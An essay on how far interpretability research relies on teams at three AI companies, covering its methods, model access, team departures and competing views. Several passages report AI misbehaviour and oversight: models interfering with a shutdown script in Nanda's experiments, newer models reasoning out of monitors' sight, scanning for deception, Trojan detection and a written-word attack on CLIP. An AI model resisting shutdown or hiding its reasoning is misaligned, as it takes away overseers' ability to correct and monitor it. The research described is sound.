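# How far interpretability research depends on teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

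## What interpretability teams do and what a field can depend on them for

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained neural network when it produces an output. Neural networks are the programs behind today's chatbots, image generators and coding assistants. Companies train them by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the program does well at a task. Academics, non-profits, start-ups and independent researchers all do interpretability research, but three of the most prominent groups work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which also train some of the most capable models. Whether the field relies too heavily on those groups depends on what they do and what everyone else gets from them.

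### Why the makers don't know

Nobody can point to the line that makes a neural network do something, as a programmer can with an ordinary program. Engineers choose the network's general layout, the data and the training rule. Training then sets the parameters, or weights, which are numbers that determine how strongly each small unit of the network (a neuron) acts on the units after it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where the grower controls the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that results.

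A company can print out every parameter of its own model, but it can't tell from those billions of numbers why the model produced one word rather than another. The lack of understanding therefore doesn't come from missing data.

Developers get around this partly by testing, but tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to test. Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's first interpretability team and then co-founded Anthropic, made this point in a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. A model can also do the right thing for the wrong reason, and its behaviour may then change when circumstances change.

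### One colour, four terms

In the same interview Olah described a neuron in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. The neuron fires at the colour yellow and at images of the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana".

That neuron is an example of a feature, a pattern of internal activity that stands for something recognisable. Researchers have two main ways to find out what a neuron stands for. They can run many images through the network and keep the ones that make the neuron fire, or they can start from a noisy image and alter it step by step to make the neuron fire more strongly, until it shows what the neuron responds to most. Olah prefers the generated images because everything in them is there as a cause of the neuron's firing, whereas the collected images show only what tends to be present when it fires.

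A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out an identifiable computation. Suppose earlier layers of the network have one feature for the colour itself, one for the letters of "yellow" and one for the letters of "lemon", all with strong positive weights into the yellow neuron. Those features and weights would be the yellow circuit. Olah compares neurons to the variables in a program and weights to its code. A reader has to know what the variables hold before the code makes sense.

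Researchers can test a proposed circuit by removing parts of the model. OpenAI researchers did this with small language models they had trained with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In one task, a model had to close a quoted string in Python code with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit they found records the opening mark, skips the text in between and copies the mark to the end. The circuit still did the task when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. The result is clean, but the task is very easy, and the researchers acknowledge that their models are far smaller than frontier models and that large parts of the computation remain unexplained.

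The yellow neuron is also unusual in standing for a single concept. A famous neuron in an early image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models, Amodei writes, they found that most neurons were a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. They explained this by superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* uses cats to explain a toy version, in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "yellow", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", so neuron 1 by itself means nothing in particular.

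A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the mixture. It is a second, smaller network that takes the model's internal activity $x$ (a list of numbers, one per neuron), turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and then tries to rebuild the original activity from that list. Calling the rebuilt version $\hat{x}$, training in the simplest form minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|.$$

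The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises having many features active at once, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that second penalty. If training works, one entry in the long list rises for the colour yellow, the word "yellow" and the word "lemon", and stays near zero otherwise. Anthropic's team found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts.

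How well the method works is in dispute. According to Astral Codex Ten, by 2024 and 2025 different teams were getting different maps of the same model, a feature that seemed to mean "God" turned out to fire on vaguely awe-inspiring text, and the maps mostly did worse than simpler methods at useful tasks such as lie detection. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal notes from Anthropic's team, still call sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. Nick Cammarata makes a more radical objection in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for that early image model, whose last layers looked incoherent because its architecture was flawed and the tools were weak, and that in networks with better architecture nearly all the neurons in the last layer are easy to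 interpret. If he is right, researchers can often study the neurons directly. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, a newsletter survey of the reactions, calls the work important and the excitement overdone. That seems a fair assessment of a working hypothesis for now.

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect one property. For example, researchers could build a probe for yellow by showing a three-neuron model many yellow things and averaging its activity, which might give (0.8, 0, 0.35). To score a new input, they multiply each neuron's activity by the matching average and add the results. An input with activity (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.665, and one with (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08. They then use examples without any yellow to choose the score above which an input counts as containing yellow.

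*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two main approaches. Researchers can start from the network and work out what its parts do, for example with a sparse autoencoder, or they can choose a concept and use a probe to look for it in the network. The paper warns that probes pick up correlations. If every yellow thing in the training set was a fruit, a probe meant to detect yellow may actually detect fruit. The first approach, reverse engineering, is the core of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to turn a network's internal computation into steps a person can follow.

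### What an ordinary customer can't see

An ordinary customer of a closed model sends it text or images and gets back an answer, sometimes with a written account of the model's reasoning. Almost none of the work in the yellow example is possible with that access, because it doesn't show which units produced the answer. Finding the neuron requires a record of the model's internal activity. Drawing the picture that activates it most also requires the parameters, because the method works backwards through them, and reading a circuit means reading parameters. Experiments on a model's internals require the ability to change its activity while it runs. For example, Anthropic's researchers turned up a single feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

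The written reasoning is a partial substitute, and it may be becoming a worse one. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement from Anthropic's team, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, people who can only read a model's outputs will see less and less of its reasoning.

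Outside researchers can get round the barrier by studying open-weight models, whose parameters some developers publish for anyone to download, or by reaching an access agreement with a developer. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed such agreements with Goodfire and three organisations that evaluate AI systems (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce). Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms under which the assessors may get model checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training), source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. He also points out that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, Goodfire's researchers get internal signals from models during training, but their results go mainly to OpenAI's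 own researchers. Apollo will publish two reports, but OpenAI may ask it to cut confidential material from them. These agreements give outsiders real access, but OpenAI decides who gets it, for how long, and on what terms.

### The three teams

Every frontier lab now has a team for working out what its own AI is doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

OpenAI's team studies models' internal representations and tries to build models whose representations are easier to understand. The team is part of the company's Safety Systems group, as OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Interpretability* shows. Dan Mossing, a former neuroscientist, leads the team. Anthropic's team looks for the causes of unwanted behaviour in Claude and for ways to detect it from the model's internals. Its best-known figure is Chris Olah, whom major press coverage has described as leading the work, according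 to the page *Chris Olah* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, uses model internals for tasks such as detecting deception and monitoring deployed systems.

The evidence of team leadership is stronger for Mossing and Nanda than for Olah. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established researchers, described each of the first two as a team leader in mentor profiles that were online in December 2025 (*Dan Mossing* and *Neel Nanda*). Press descriptions of Olah don't establish his job title. The Catholic Herald's *The machine in the garden*, from October 2026, describes him as a co-founder and leading researcher, but Jack Lindsey wrote the team's statement of priorities in December.

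### Five kinds of dependence

A field depends on a company to the extent that it would lose something if the company withdrew. Interpretability could lose people, models and computing power, tools, training for newcomers, and the company's influence over the direction of research. These should be counted separately, because a company can matter a great deal for one and hardly at all for another.

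Most obviously, the field depends on these teams for people. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which reports circuits traced in a commercial model, has 27 authors, all at Anthropic. If Anthropic closed the team, its researchers would keep their knowledge, so the field would lose only those who didn't continue the work elsewhere.

The same study shows how interpretability research depends on access to models. It examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose parameters Anthropic has not released, so no outsider could have done the work without the company's permission. The dependence on computing power is less clear. Amodei says that many parts of interpretability do not need huge computing resources, as part of his argument that more academics should join the field.

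One example of a shared tool is Microscope, a website where OpenAI let anyone look up any neuron in an image-recognition network and see what made it fire. OpenAI did the work once and every researcher could use it, but a website lasts only as long as somebody hosts it. Published code is safer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, and they released the code with a demonstration on an open-weight model. People who have downloaded the code would still have it whatever Anthropic did next.

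That project also came out of a training scheme, the Anthropic Fellows Program. The clearest example of training is Nanda's supervision of about 50 people through MATS. If his team closed, they would keep their skills, but the places for the next 50 might be lost.

Influence over the field's direction is the hardest kind to measure. Cammarata's essay describes an example. He says the early evidence of tangled neurons convinced much of the field, himself included, that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Much of that evidence came from one image model that Olah and his collaborators studied at Google and OpenAI, and researchers usually responded by training a second network to untangle the concepts. Whether or not Cammarata is right that everyone misread the evidence, a small group's interpretation of one model shaped what many other people worked on for years. Free tools can have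 the same effect. Microscope made one network much easier to study than others, which gave researchers a reason to choose it.

### Dissolved, departed or redirected

News about these teams often runs together three different events, and each of them costs the field something different.

When a company dissolves a team, the team's shared plan ends, and usually its hiring does too. The staff may well stay at the company in other groups, with the same access to the same models. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of much more capable AI, in May 2024.

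Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and helped start Anthropic with some of his colleagues. They kept their skills and ideas but lost the use of OpenAI's unreleased models, so for the field their departure was closer to a transfer than a loss. A team can also continue after its leader leaves. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, recounts that Nanda joined DeepMind's team expecting to be an individual contributor and took over when its lead stepped down.

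A team can also keep its people, models and computers but change what it studies. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described his team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to work it can test on today's models. A year later, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved from a long-term attempt to understand networks fully towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A headcount would not show either change. But outside researchers who relied on those teams to fully reverse-engineer large closed models now have to hope that some of them continue, or try it themselves on an open-weight model.

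## Three views on resting a field on company teams

Researchers disagree about whether outsiders should have relied on company teams. Some think the work has to happen inside the companies, because only they have the newest models. Others think company backing is too unreliable for a field to depend on. A third group thinks the companies matter less than the other two groups think, because the field depends on people, published methods and open-weight models, which a company can't take back.

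One person can hold more than one of these views. Chris Olah, for example, made the fullest case for working inside a company, but said in the same interview that many people outside one could do the work too.

### The work belongs where the models are built

Olah made his argument to 80,000 Hours in 2021, some months after leaving OpenAI, when Anthropic had 17 employees and no office. He was explaining why people who worry about dangerous AI would start a company that trains large models. His argument was about safety research in general, including interpretability.

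Olah started from the premises that society would keep building larger models whatever Anthropic did, short of something dramatic, and that large models differ in kind from small ones. Some of the largest language models of the time gave wrong answers to questions they could demonstrably answer correctly. Olah first called this lying, then decided that "bullshit" was more accurate. Nobody could have studied the problem in small models, which struggled to produce a coherent sentence. He also gave the example of arithmetic. A model's overall error falls smoothly as the model grows, but some kinds of arithmetic appear abruptly at a certain size. Olah suspected that the underlying circuit changes abruptly too, in which case a researcher with only small models would be unable to find it.

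If both premises hold, safety researchers have two options. They can study models that other people have produced, which would leave them roughly one to three years behind, and Olah called catching up from behind "a losing game". Or they can put safety research and model training in the same organisation and study the largest models as they appear.

Olah said the figure of one to three years was his own estimate and depended on the institution. He put academic labs at the long end of that range, because many had only a couple of GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing in AI) and no experience of training even moderately large models. A safety team inside a company that trains large models would still be about a year behind, or perhaps six months, if it didn't work closely with the people doing the training. Such a team needs special infrastructure, and large models cost a lot to run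 as well as to train. The people who trained the model may be the only ones who know how to work with it, and it is hard to join their project while they are still working on it, so the safety team waits until somebody has polished the model and handed it over.

Olah thought people underrated the infrastructure. The largest models are so unwieldy that much of the usual software doesn't work on them, so a safety team has to build its own tools before it can begin. Anthropic was already spending tens of millions of dollars a year on its computing cluster, and its researchers were maintaining the machines because it hadn't yet hired engineers to do it.

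A delay of a year or two matters most if the important safety research can be done only at the end, on systems powerful enough to transform society. Olah said he sometimes heard this worry from people in AI safety. If they are right, shortening the delay by two years would give researchers two more years to work on those systems.

Olah also described the output of safety research as the effort that goes into it multiplied by the effectiveness of that effort, which depends on access to large models. As an illustration, he suggested that access might make researchers 20 times as effective. Ten researchers with access would then get as much done as 200 without it, and the number of interpretability researchers at universities would hardly matter. If the ratio were 1 to 1, only the number of researchers would matter. For evidence, he cited the study that found the yellow neuron in CLIP and a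 paper on training models from human preferences, both of which he said needed state-of-the-art models.

The argument is strongest on cost and infrastructure, which Olah had dealt with himself. The lags are only his guess, and he was recruiting for a company he had just helped to start. But people who weren't recruiting have made a similar point. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, attacked the company's record but still called it arguably the best place in the world to work for a researcher worried about AI risk, partly because it had the best systems to study.

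A more serious difficulty is that a network's age probably isn't what holds researchers back when they can explain less than a millionth of it. Olah said the same day that he thought the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He also believed in universality, the idea that networks with different designs and training data form the same features and circuits. If that is right, much of what researchers learn from an old model will apply to a new one.

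CLIP provides evidence for both sides. Its early layers contained much the same features as earlier image models, but its last layers contained abstract neurons, such as the yellow one, that were unlike anything Olah's team had seen in a vision model. A researcher limited to older models would have been right about the early layers but wouldn't have known that the abstract neurons existed.

Another objection is that a company that trains large models to study them may speed up the race it fears. Olah sympathized, but he thought one more company would speed it up only slightly, and that the company's conduct, including how it marketed its models, mattered more than its size. He added that even people who want a halt to large models should want researchers working on them, because he couldn't see where else the evidence for a halt would come from.

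Dario Amodei argued in 2025 that interpretability is in a race with the intelligence of models. He was willing to bet that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, but he also thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both arrived on the earliest of these dates, the systems would exist about four years before there was a reliable way to examine them. Anthropic set itself a goal for 2027 that was less ambitious than a full scan, and Amodei stressed that partial progress counts, since every advance makes it easier to find a model's faults.

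He wanted developers to scan a model for signs of deception or power-seeking, treat any problems with further training, and scan again, as a doctor would with a patient. He expected such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to deploy its most capable models. The need to test before release is a better reason than speed for putting teams inside companies, because the developer is often the only one who has the model at that point. A university group that gets the model a year later can check the findings, but too late to stop the release.

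The problem gets worse if AI systems begin to do AI research. Wiblin suggested to Neel Nanda that new models might then arrive every few months, each built so differently from the last that methods developed on one would fail on the next. Nanda agreed that this was very concerning. But he didn't think interpretability was at a greater disadvantage than other safety research, because the same AI systems could also speed up interpretability work.

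People outside the companies share the concern about pace. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey written mostly by academics, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the "interpretability gap" may widen as models grow. By this they mean the gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

Amodei treats company teams as necessary but not enough. He urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to spend more on interpretability and asked many more academics to join in. He also wanted governments to make companies disclose how they test their models. And he wanted them to restrict chip exports to China, so that democracies would have a lead of a year or two and could use part of it to work on interpretability.

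### Company backing is unreliable

A team benefits from being close to the newest models only while the company supports it. When OpenAI created its Superalignment team, it publicly promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that it had been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved it. Salib argues that OpenAI had not simply closed a team it no longer needed, because the two leaders could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable but left instead. That is a lot to infer about a company's motives from two resignations. For researchers who depend on such a team, though, the motive matters less than the fact that people outside OpenAI had no way to enforce its promise.

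The wider critique of company research predates that episode and applies even if everyone keeps their promises. Neil Thompson and Nur Ahmed of MIT and Muntasir Wahed of Virginia Tech argued in the journal *Science* in 2023 that companies had come to dominate computing power, data and skilled people, and therefore results. Thompson told MIT Sloan that their research indicated academics were being priced out.

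About 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company co-author rose more slowly, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. In 2021, US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion.

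Thompson and his co-authors think AI doesn't divide, as many sciences do, into basic research done mostly at universities and applied work done by companies. Google researchers invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and companies put it into products almost at once. Whoever pays for the applied work therefore also steers the basic science, and companies have reason to steer it towards whatever makes money. Thompson and his co-authors grant that companies give a lot back, including free software that most academics use. But they fear that academics who can't see inside company models or build comparable ones will be unable to interpret them. They want enough capacity outside companies to audit company models or build alternatives, rather than a particular share of the research for universities. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing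 influence of industry* adds a worry from economics, that concentration in a few companies could reduce competition in research itself.

These figures cover AI research as a whole and end around 2021. Interpretability could be an exception if Amodei is right that much of it needs little computing power.

Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries that have to explain their decisions, such as mortgage lending, where the law can require it. He told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more themselves. This commercial pressure may well make funding steadier, since a team that earns money is harder to cut. But it may also lead teams to put the questions customers pay for ahead of those that matter most for safety.

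A company that wants a unique advantage also has a reason to keep its methods to itself. In 2021, Olah told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic planned to share its safety work with the world. Anthropic can publish its methods and still sell products based on them, but it decides which results are safety knowledge and which are trade secrets. OpenAI kept similar control when it reserved the right to ask Apollo Research to cut confidential material from Apollo's reports. This control is not evidence that any company has suppressed an interpretability result.

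Companies aren't the only source of secrecy either. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recount that until mid-2023 researchers shared most mechanistic interpretability work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing at all, fearing that the results would help others build more dangerous systems. An independent researcher could withhold results for that reason as easily as a company could.

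Researchers can also feel pressure without being given orders. People like to produce work that excites their colleagues, and many people at an AI company are trying to make its models more capable. Observers of Anthropic disagree about how much this affects its interpretability team, and both sides say they are guessing. Some suspect the effect is substantial, while others think the team chooses its research with almost complete freedom and the company influences it mainly by choosing whom to hire.

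The last complaint is that researchers ask too narrow a set of questions. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made this complaint in his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a series of blog posts that he discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023). He thought interpretability researchers in AI safety spent too much time reverse-engineering simple behaviours by hand and too little time building tools that engineers could use to find faults.

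One of Casper's examples is a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a bottle of milk to somebody, the model fills in "Mary". The researchers who found the circuit explained that the model finds the names, discards any that appear twice and outputs the one left over. Casper tried a harder sentence. Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to somebody. The rule gives "Alice", because hers is the only name that appears once, but the model correctly gives "Charlie". So the explanation covered a restricted set of sentences but not the model's more general ability. Casper wanted benchmarks instead, and in a separate paper he tested whether interpretability tools could find Trojans, which are hidden faults planted in a network.

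Casper also thought these researchers ignored relevant work outside their own circle, and he made that case in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*. A reader who praised the post listed the likely problems as duplicated work, poor choices of direction and slower exchange of ideas. Much of the research Casper criticised either came from Olah's groups at Google and OpenAI or was inspired by them. But he made the same criticisms of non-profits, so company ownership alone can't explain the narrowness.

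Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how a company's choices can influence researchers outside it. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models since at least 2016, and had their own workshop from 2018. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI in 2020 to distinguish his work on image models from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. When he and his colleagues moved to Anthropic and turned to language models, a second community formed around their work, largely unaware of the first. Members of the older community publicly complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods.

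According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, work from Anthropic often becomes the newer community's focus. They cite 11 papers and posts that followed Anthropic's promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, although language researchers had been using sparse methods for years. In their account, money and attention then drew in the older community as well. Charities had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and prospective students were asking for it by name.

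Citations may amplify the effect. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites an earlier study which found that AI papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as other AI papers. Researchers may be following company names, or the papers may be more useful because companies have larger models and more engineers. Either way, a research direction that a company chooses starts with a larger audience.

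Companies can also set the agenda more directly. In August 2025, Anthropic and Goodfire invited academics and industry researchers to a meeting on the next five years of interpretability. Potts (2025) publicly posted a draft of his contribution, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, so that people who weren't invited could argue with it. The hosts of such a meeting choose the topic and the guests, but they also have to listen to the guests, so each side can influence the other.

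### People, methods and open models outlast a company's decision

An interviewer for 80,000 Hours asked Olah whether people with small budgets could still contribute as models grew. Olah said that interpretability researchers don't all need to train models. A few organisations could train them once, and many people could then study them. He admitted to a slightly selfish interest in promoting this view. He compared AI with physics and astronomy, where no single laboratory can build a CERN or a Hubble telescope and researchers have worked out ways to share them.

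He also said his proposal raised the problem of how to give everybody those models responsibly and safely. The comparison with a telescope fails here because a powerful model, unlike a telescope, may be harmful in some people's hands.

The history of mechanistic interpretability is evidence that a research programme can continue after its researchers leave a company. Olah and his collaborators published a series of articles on circuits while he was at OpenAI. At Anthropic, they began a second series that applied the same approach to language models.

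The ideas are also older than the three companies. The survey by Barez and colleagues begins its history in the 1960s. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks learn to spread a concept across many neurons. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman tracked the internal states of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. Sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding research from the 1990s. The survey has 27 authors, only one of whom lists a frontier company as an affiliation (Anthropic, alongside MIT). It comes with code notebooks that reproduce key findings, so a student could learn much of the field from it without help from the three companies.

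Saphra and Wiegreffe think that if people worried about AI risk lost interest in mechanistic interpretability, many researchers might leave and some generous funding could disappear. They think others would carry on "as long as there are opaque models to understand."

Nanda works at Google DeepMind and thinks a lot of great interpretability research happens outside the big companies. He gave Wiblin an example from his own team. In some experiments, models told to solve maths problems interfered with a script that was about to shut them down, which looked like an instinct for survival. A colleague of Nanda's read the models' written reasoning and concluded that they were confused about what the user wanted. When the colleague changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the resistance fell to zero. Nanda said anybody could have done this with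 a good open reasoning model.

The example is fair but easy, because the researchers read text and changed prompts and never had to look inside the network. Nanda argues that work that does look inside can also be done with little computing power. Interpretability researchers don't have to train a language model, and when they need something that takes a lot of computing power to train, such as a sparse autoencoder, they can train it once and then use it many times with little more. He expects this to matter more as AI systems take over coding and other research labour, because computing power will then limit research, and fields that need little of it should do well.

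People who take this view also tend to attribute changes of direction to the science. Nanda told Wiblin that he had once seen a low chance that interpretability would be an enormous success and now saw a high chance of a moderate one. He gave technical reasons, including disappointing results from sparse autoencoders. Researchers outside the companies had similar doubts. Casper was asking for practical tools and benchmarks in 2023, well before Nanda's team changed course. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* describes an intensifying debate among experts about whether the research is worth doing at all. Because people inside and outside the companies reached similar conclusions, the evidence probably influenced them.

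The scientific argument may not be the whole explanation. A company has its own reasons to favor research that produces useful results soon, so its managers will be more receptive to a scientific argument for such research than to one against it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the argument persuaded the managers or whether they accepted it because it suited them.

### Four questions of fact

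Much of this disagreement turns on four questions that evidence could help to answer.

1. Are departures losses or transfers? Even a researcher who carries on elsewhere loses access to the company's models. With Olah's 20 to 1 ratio that is a heavy loss, and with a ratio near 1 to 1 it is hardly a loss at all. To find out, one has to know where people went and what they published afterwards. Traffic in the other direction counts too. A footnote in the list of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues marks work done before joining Anthropic. When people move into the companies, other organisations lose them, though the field may gain from the models they can then study.

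2. Does steady backing bring a steady agenda? Critics of company research often treat money and direction as one problem, as if a secure team would stick to its plans. But a company could double a team's budget and drop the project that outsiders were waiting for. A university group with short grants could spend ten years on the same question. The test is to follow each team's size and its stated aims separately over several years and see whether they move together.

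3. Who decides changes of direction? The published reasons usually come from people who still work at the company, and they may be entirely sincere and still leave something out. Timing helps, because a change that follows a run of failed experiments looks different from one that follows a reorganisation. So do the accounts of people who have left. Small cases can be informative as well. Nanda mentioned that his manager found the shutdown question boring, and the team investigated it anyway, which suggests some freedom over small projects and tells us little about large ones.

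4. Could others carry on? The answer depends on the kind of work. Anyone can read the reasoning of an open-weight model today, and nobody outside a company can examine its unreleased model without permission. Most interpretability research falls between those cases. Whether outsiders could take it over depends on how far the models they can get lag behind the best ones, whether findings from the older models still hold for the newer ones, and whether anybody would pay for the engineers. Olah's estimate of the lag dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed and when Anthropic had not yet released a model.

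## OpenAI's team left, was rebuilt and was reorganised

OpenAI lost the leader of its interpretability team in 2020 and several senior safety researchers in 2024, so its history is a good test of whether departures end research or move it elsewhere. The research had already moved once, from Google to OpenAI.

### From Google to OpenAI

Chris Olah spent four years at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, before he joined OpenAI. At Google he built tools that show what a neural network responds to, and 80,000 Hours credits him with pioneering the computer-generated images that show what makes a neuron fire. He was also second author on the 2015 announcement of DeepDream, a Google program whose dreamlike pictures spread widely online. He had no university degree, and in 2012 had taken a $100,000 Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to do research or start a company instead of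 going to university.

In 2017 OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict the next character in a text and found that one of its neurons tracked whether the text was positive or negative. The neuron worked as a state-of-the-art sentiment classifier, although nobody had trained it to be one. Frontier Voices' *Interpretability*, a digest of statements by AI company leaders, reports that the result convinced the team that larger models would work.

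Olah helped start Distill, an online machine learning journal whose articles could contain interactive diagrams. According to Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)*, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research set it up in March 2017 (Wiblin's introduction to the Olah interview gives 2018). Olah edited it with Shan Carter and Arvind Satyanarayan. The editors were volunteers with other jobs, and on some early articles they spent more than 50 hours helping the authors with diagrams and prose. Researchers from different institutions could publish together there without putting their work on one employer's website.

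In March 2020 Olah's group at OpenAI, the Clarity team, began a series of Distill articles called Circuits. They studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons, and planned to work out what each neuron did and how it connected to the others. InceptionV1 came from Google, but it was public, so Olah could keep studying it after he changed employers. Anyone could join the Circuits chat channel, and newcomers who asked there might get a small project to work on.

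The first article made three claims.

1. Features are the basic units of a neural network. Each corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activity, meaning a set of neurons firing in fixed proportions, and researchers can study it rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks.

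The series supported these claims with small cases that other people could check. Image networks, for example, tend to detect dogs facing left and dogs facing right separately and then combine the two. Every vision model the team explored in detail had curve-detecting neurons. The team also worked out the steps of one learned algorithm from a network's weights, then built a network from scratch that did the same thing. This is a demanding test, because nobody could choose the right weights from a vague account of what a neuron does.

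Researchers can learn little about a whole network from small cases, though. One early worry was that they might learn to explain 95% of a network while the other 5% contained something dangerous. They could address this by rebuilding the network from the 95% alone and measuring how much worse it performs. But in 2021 researchers understood far too little of any large language model to try this.

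### A study that needed OpenAI's newest model

Almost any institution with enough patient researchers could have produced the Circuits articles. The team's study of OpenAI's CLIP model is better evidence that working inside a company helps. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) showed that many of CLIP's neurons respond to a concept in several forms. One neuron, for instance, responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to his written name.

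The paper's list of author contributions shows how much the team gained from being close to the people who built the model. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. He also gave weekly advice to Gabriel Goh, who led the research. After the group discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford suggested testing whether written words in a picture could fool it. Chelsea Voss confirmed that they could and found naturally occurring examples.

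If an academic group had obtained the model, it could have found the Spider-Man neuron later. But it would have been much less likely to get weekly advice from the developer, and might have taken longer to think of the attack. OpenAI's team avoided the wait for a finished model that Olah described in his interview.

Goh and Michael Petrov added CLIP to the Microscope website, where people outside OpenAI could inspect its neurons but couldn't run new experiments on it.

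### Who went to Anthropic

Olah left in December 2020, and Anthropic was publicly announced in 2021. The CLIP paper, published on 4 March 2021, includes the employers its authors gave, which show where the group worked about three months after he left. The table lists those employers alongside what is known about the later work of the nine people who wrote the Circuits series.

| Circuits author | Employer on the CLIP paper, March 2021 | Later position or work |
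|---|---|---|
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI | Supplied the idea for a later OpenAI method; wrote an essay for Goodfire |
| Shan Carter | Observable | Anthropic's interpretability team by April 2024 |
| Ben Egan | Not an author | – |
| Gabriel Goh | OpenAI | – |
| Swee Kiat Lim | Not an author | – |
| Chris Olah | None given | Anthropic |
| Michael Petrov | OpenAI | – |
| Ludwig Schubert | None given | – |
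| Chelsea Voss | OpenAI | – |

The team clearly didn't all move together. Four of the nine still gave OpenAI as their employer after Olah had left, and Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) called Goh the company's lead researcher on Clarity. Carter was at Observable in March 2021. The April 2024 *Circuits Updates* names him alongside Olah in a recruitment notice from Anthropic's team, and both men co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 paper on circuit tracing, which Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* cites. The table is missing too many later positions to show how many of the nine eventually left OpenAI or gave up interpretability.

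OpenAI's interpretability programme moved to Anthropic more completely than its team did. Anthropic's team says on its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where it publishes its research, that its study of language models "builds heavily" on the Distill series, which ended in April 2021. Anthropic had only just started when it published its first major paper there in December 2021, eight months after the Distill series ended. OpenAI didn't publish its next major interpretability paper until May 2023, about 25 months after the series ended.

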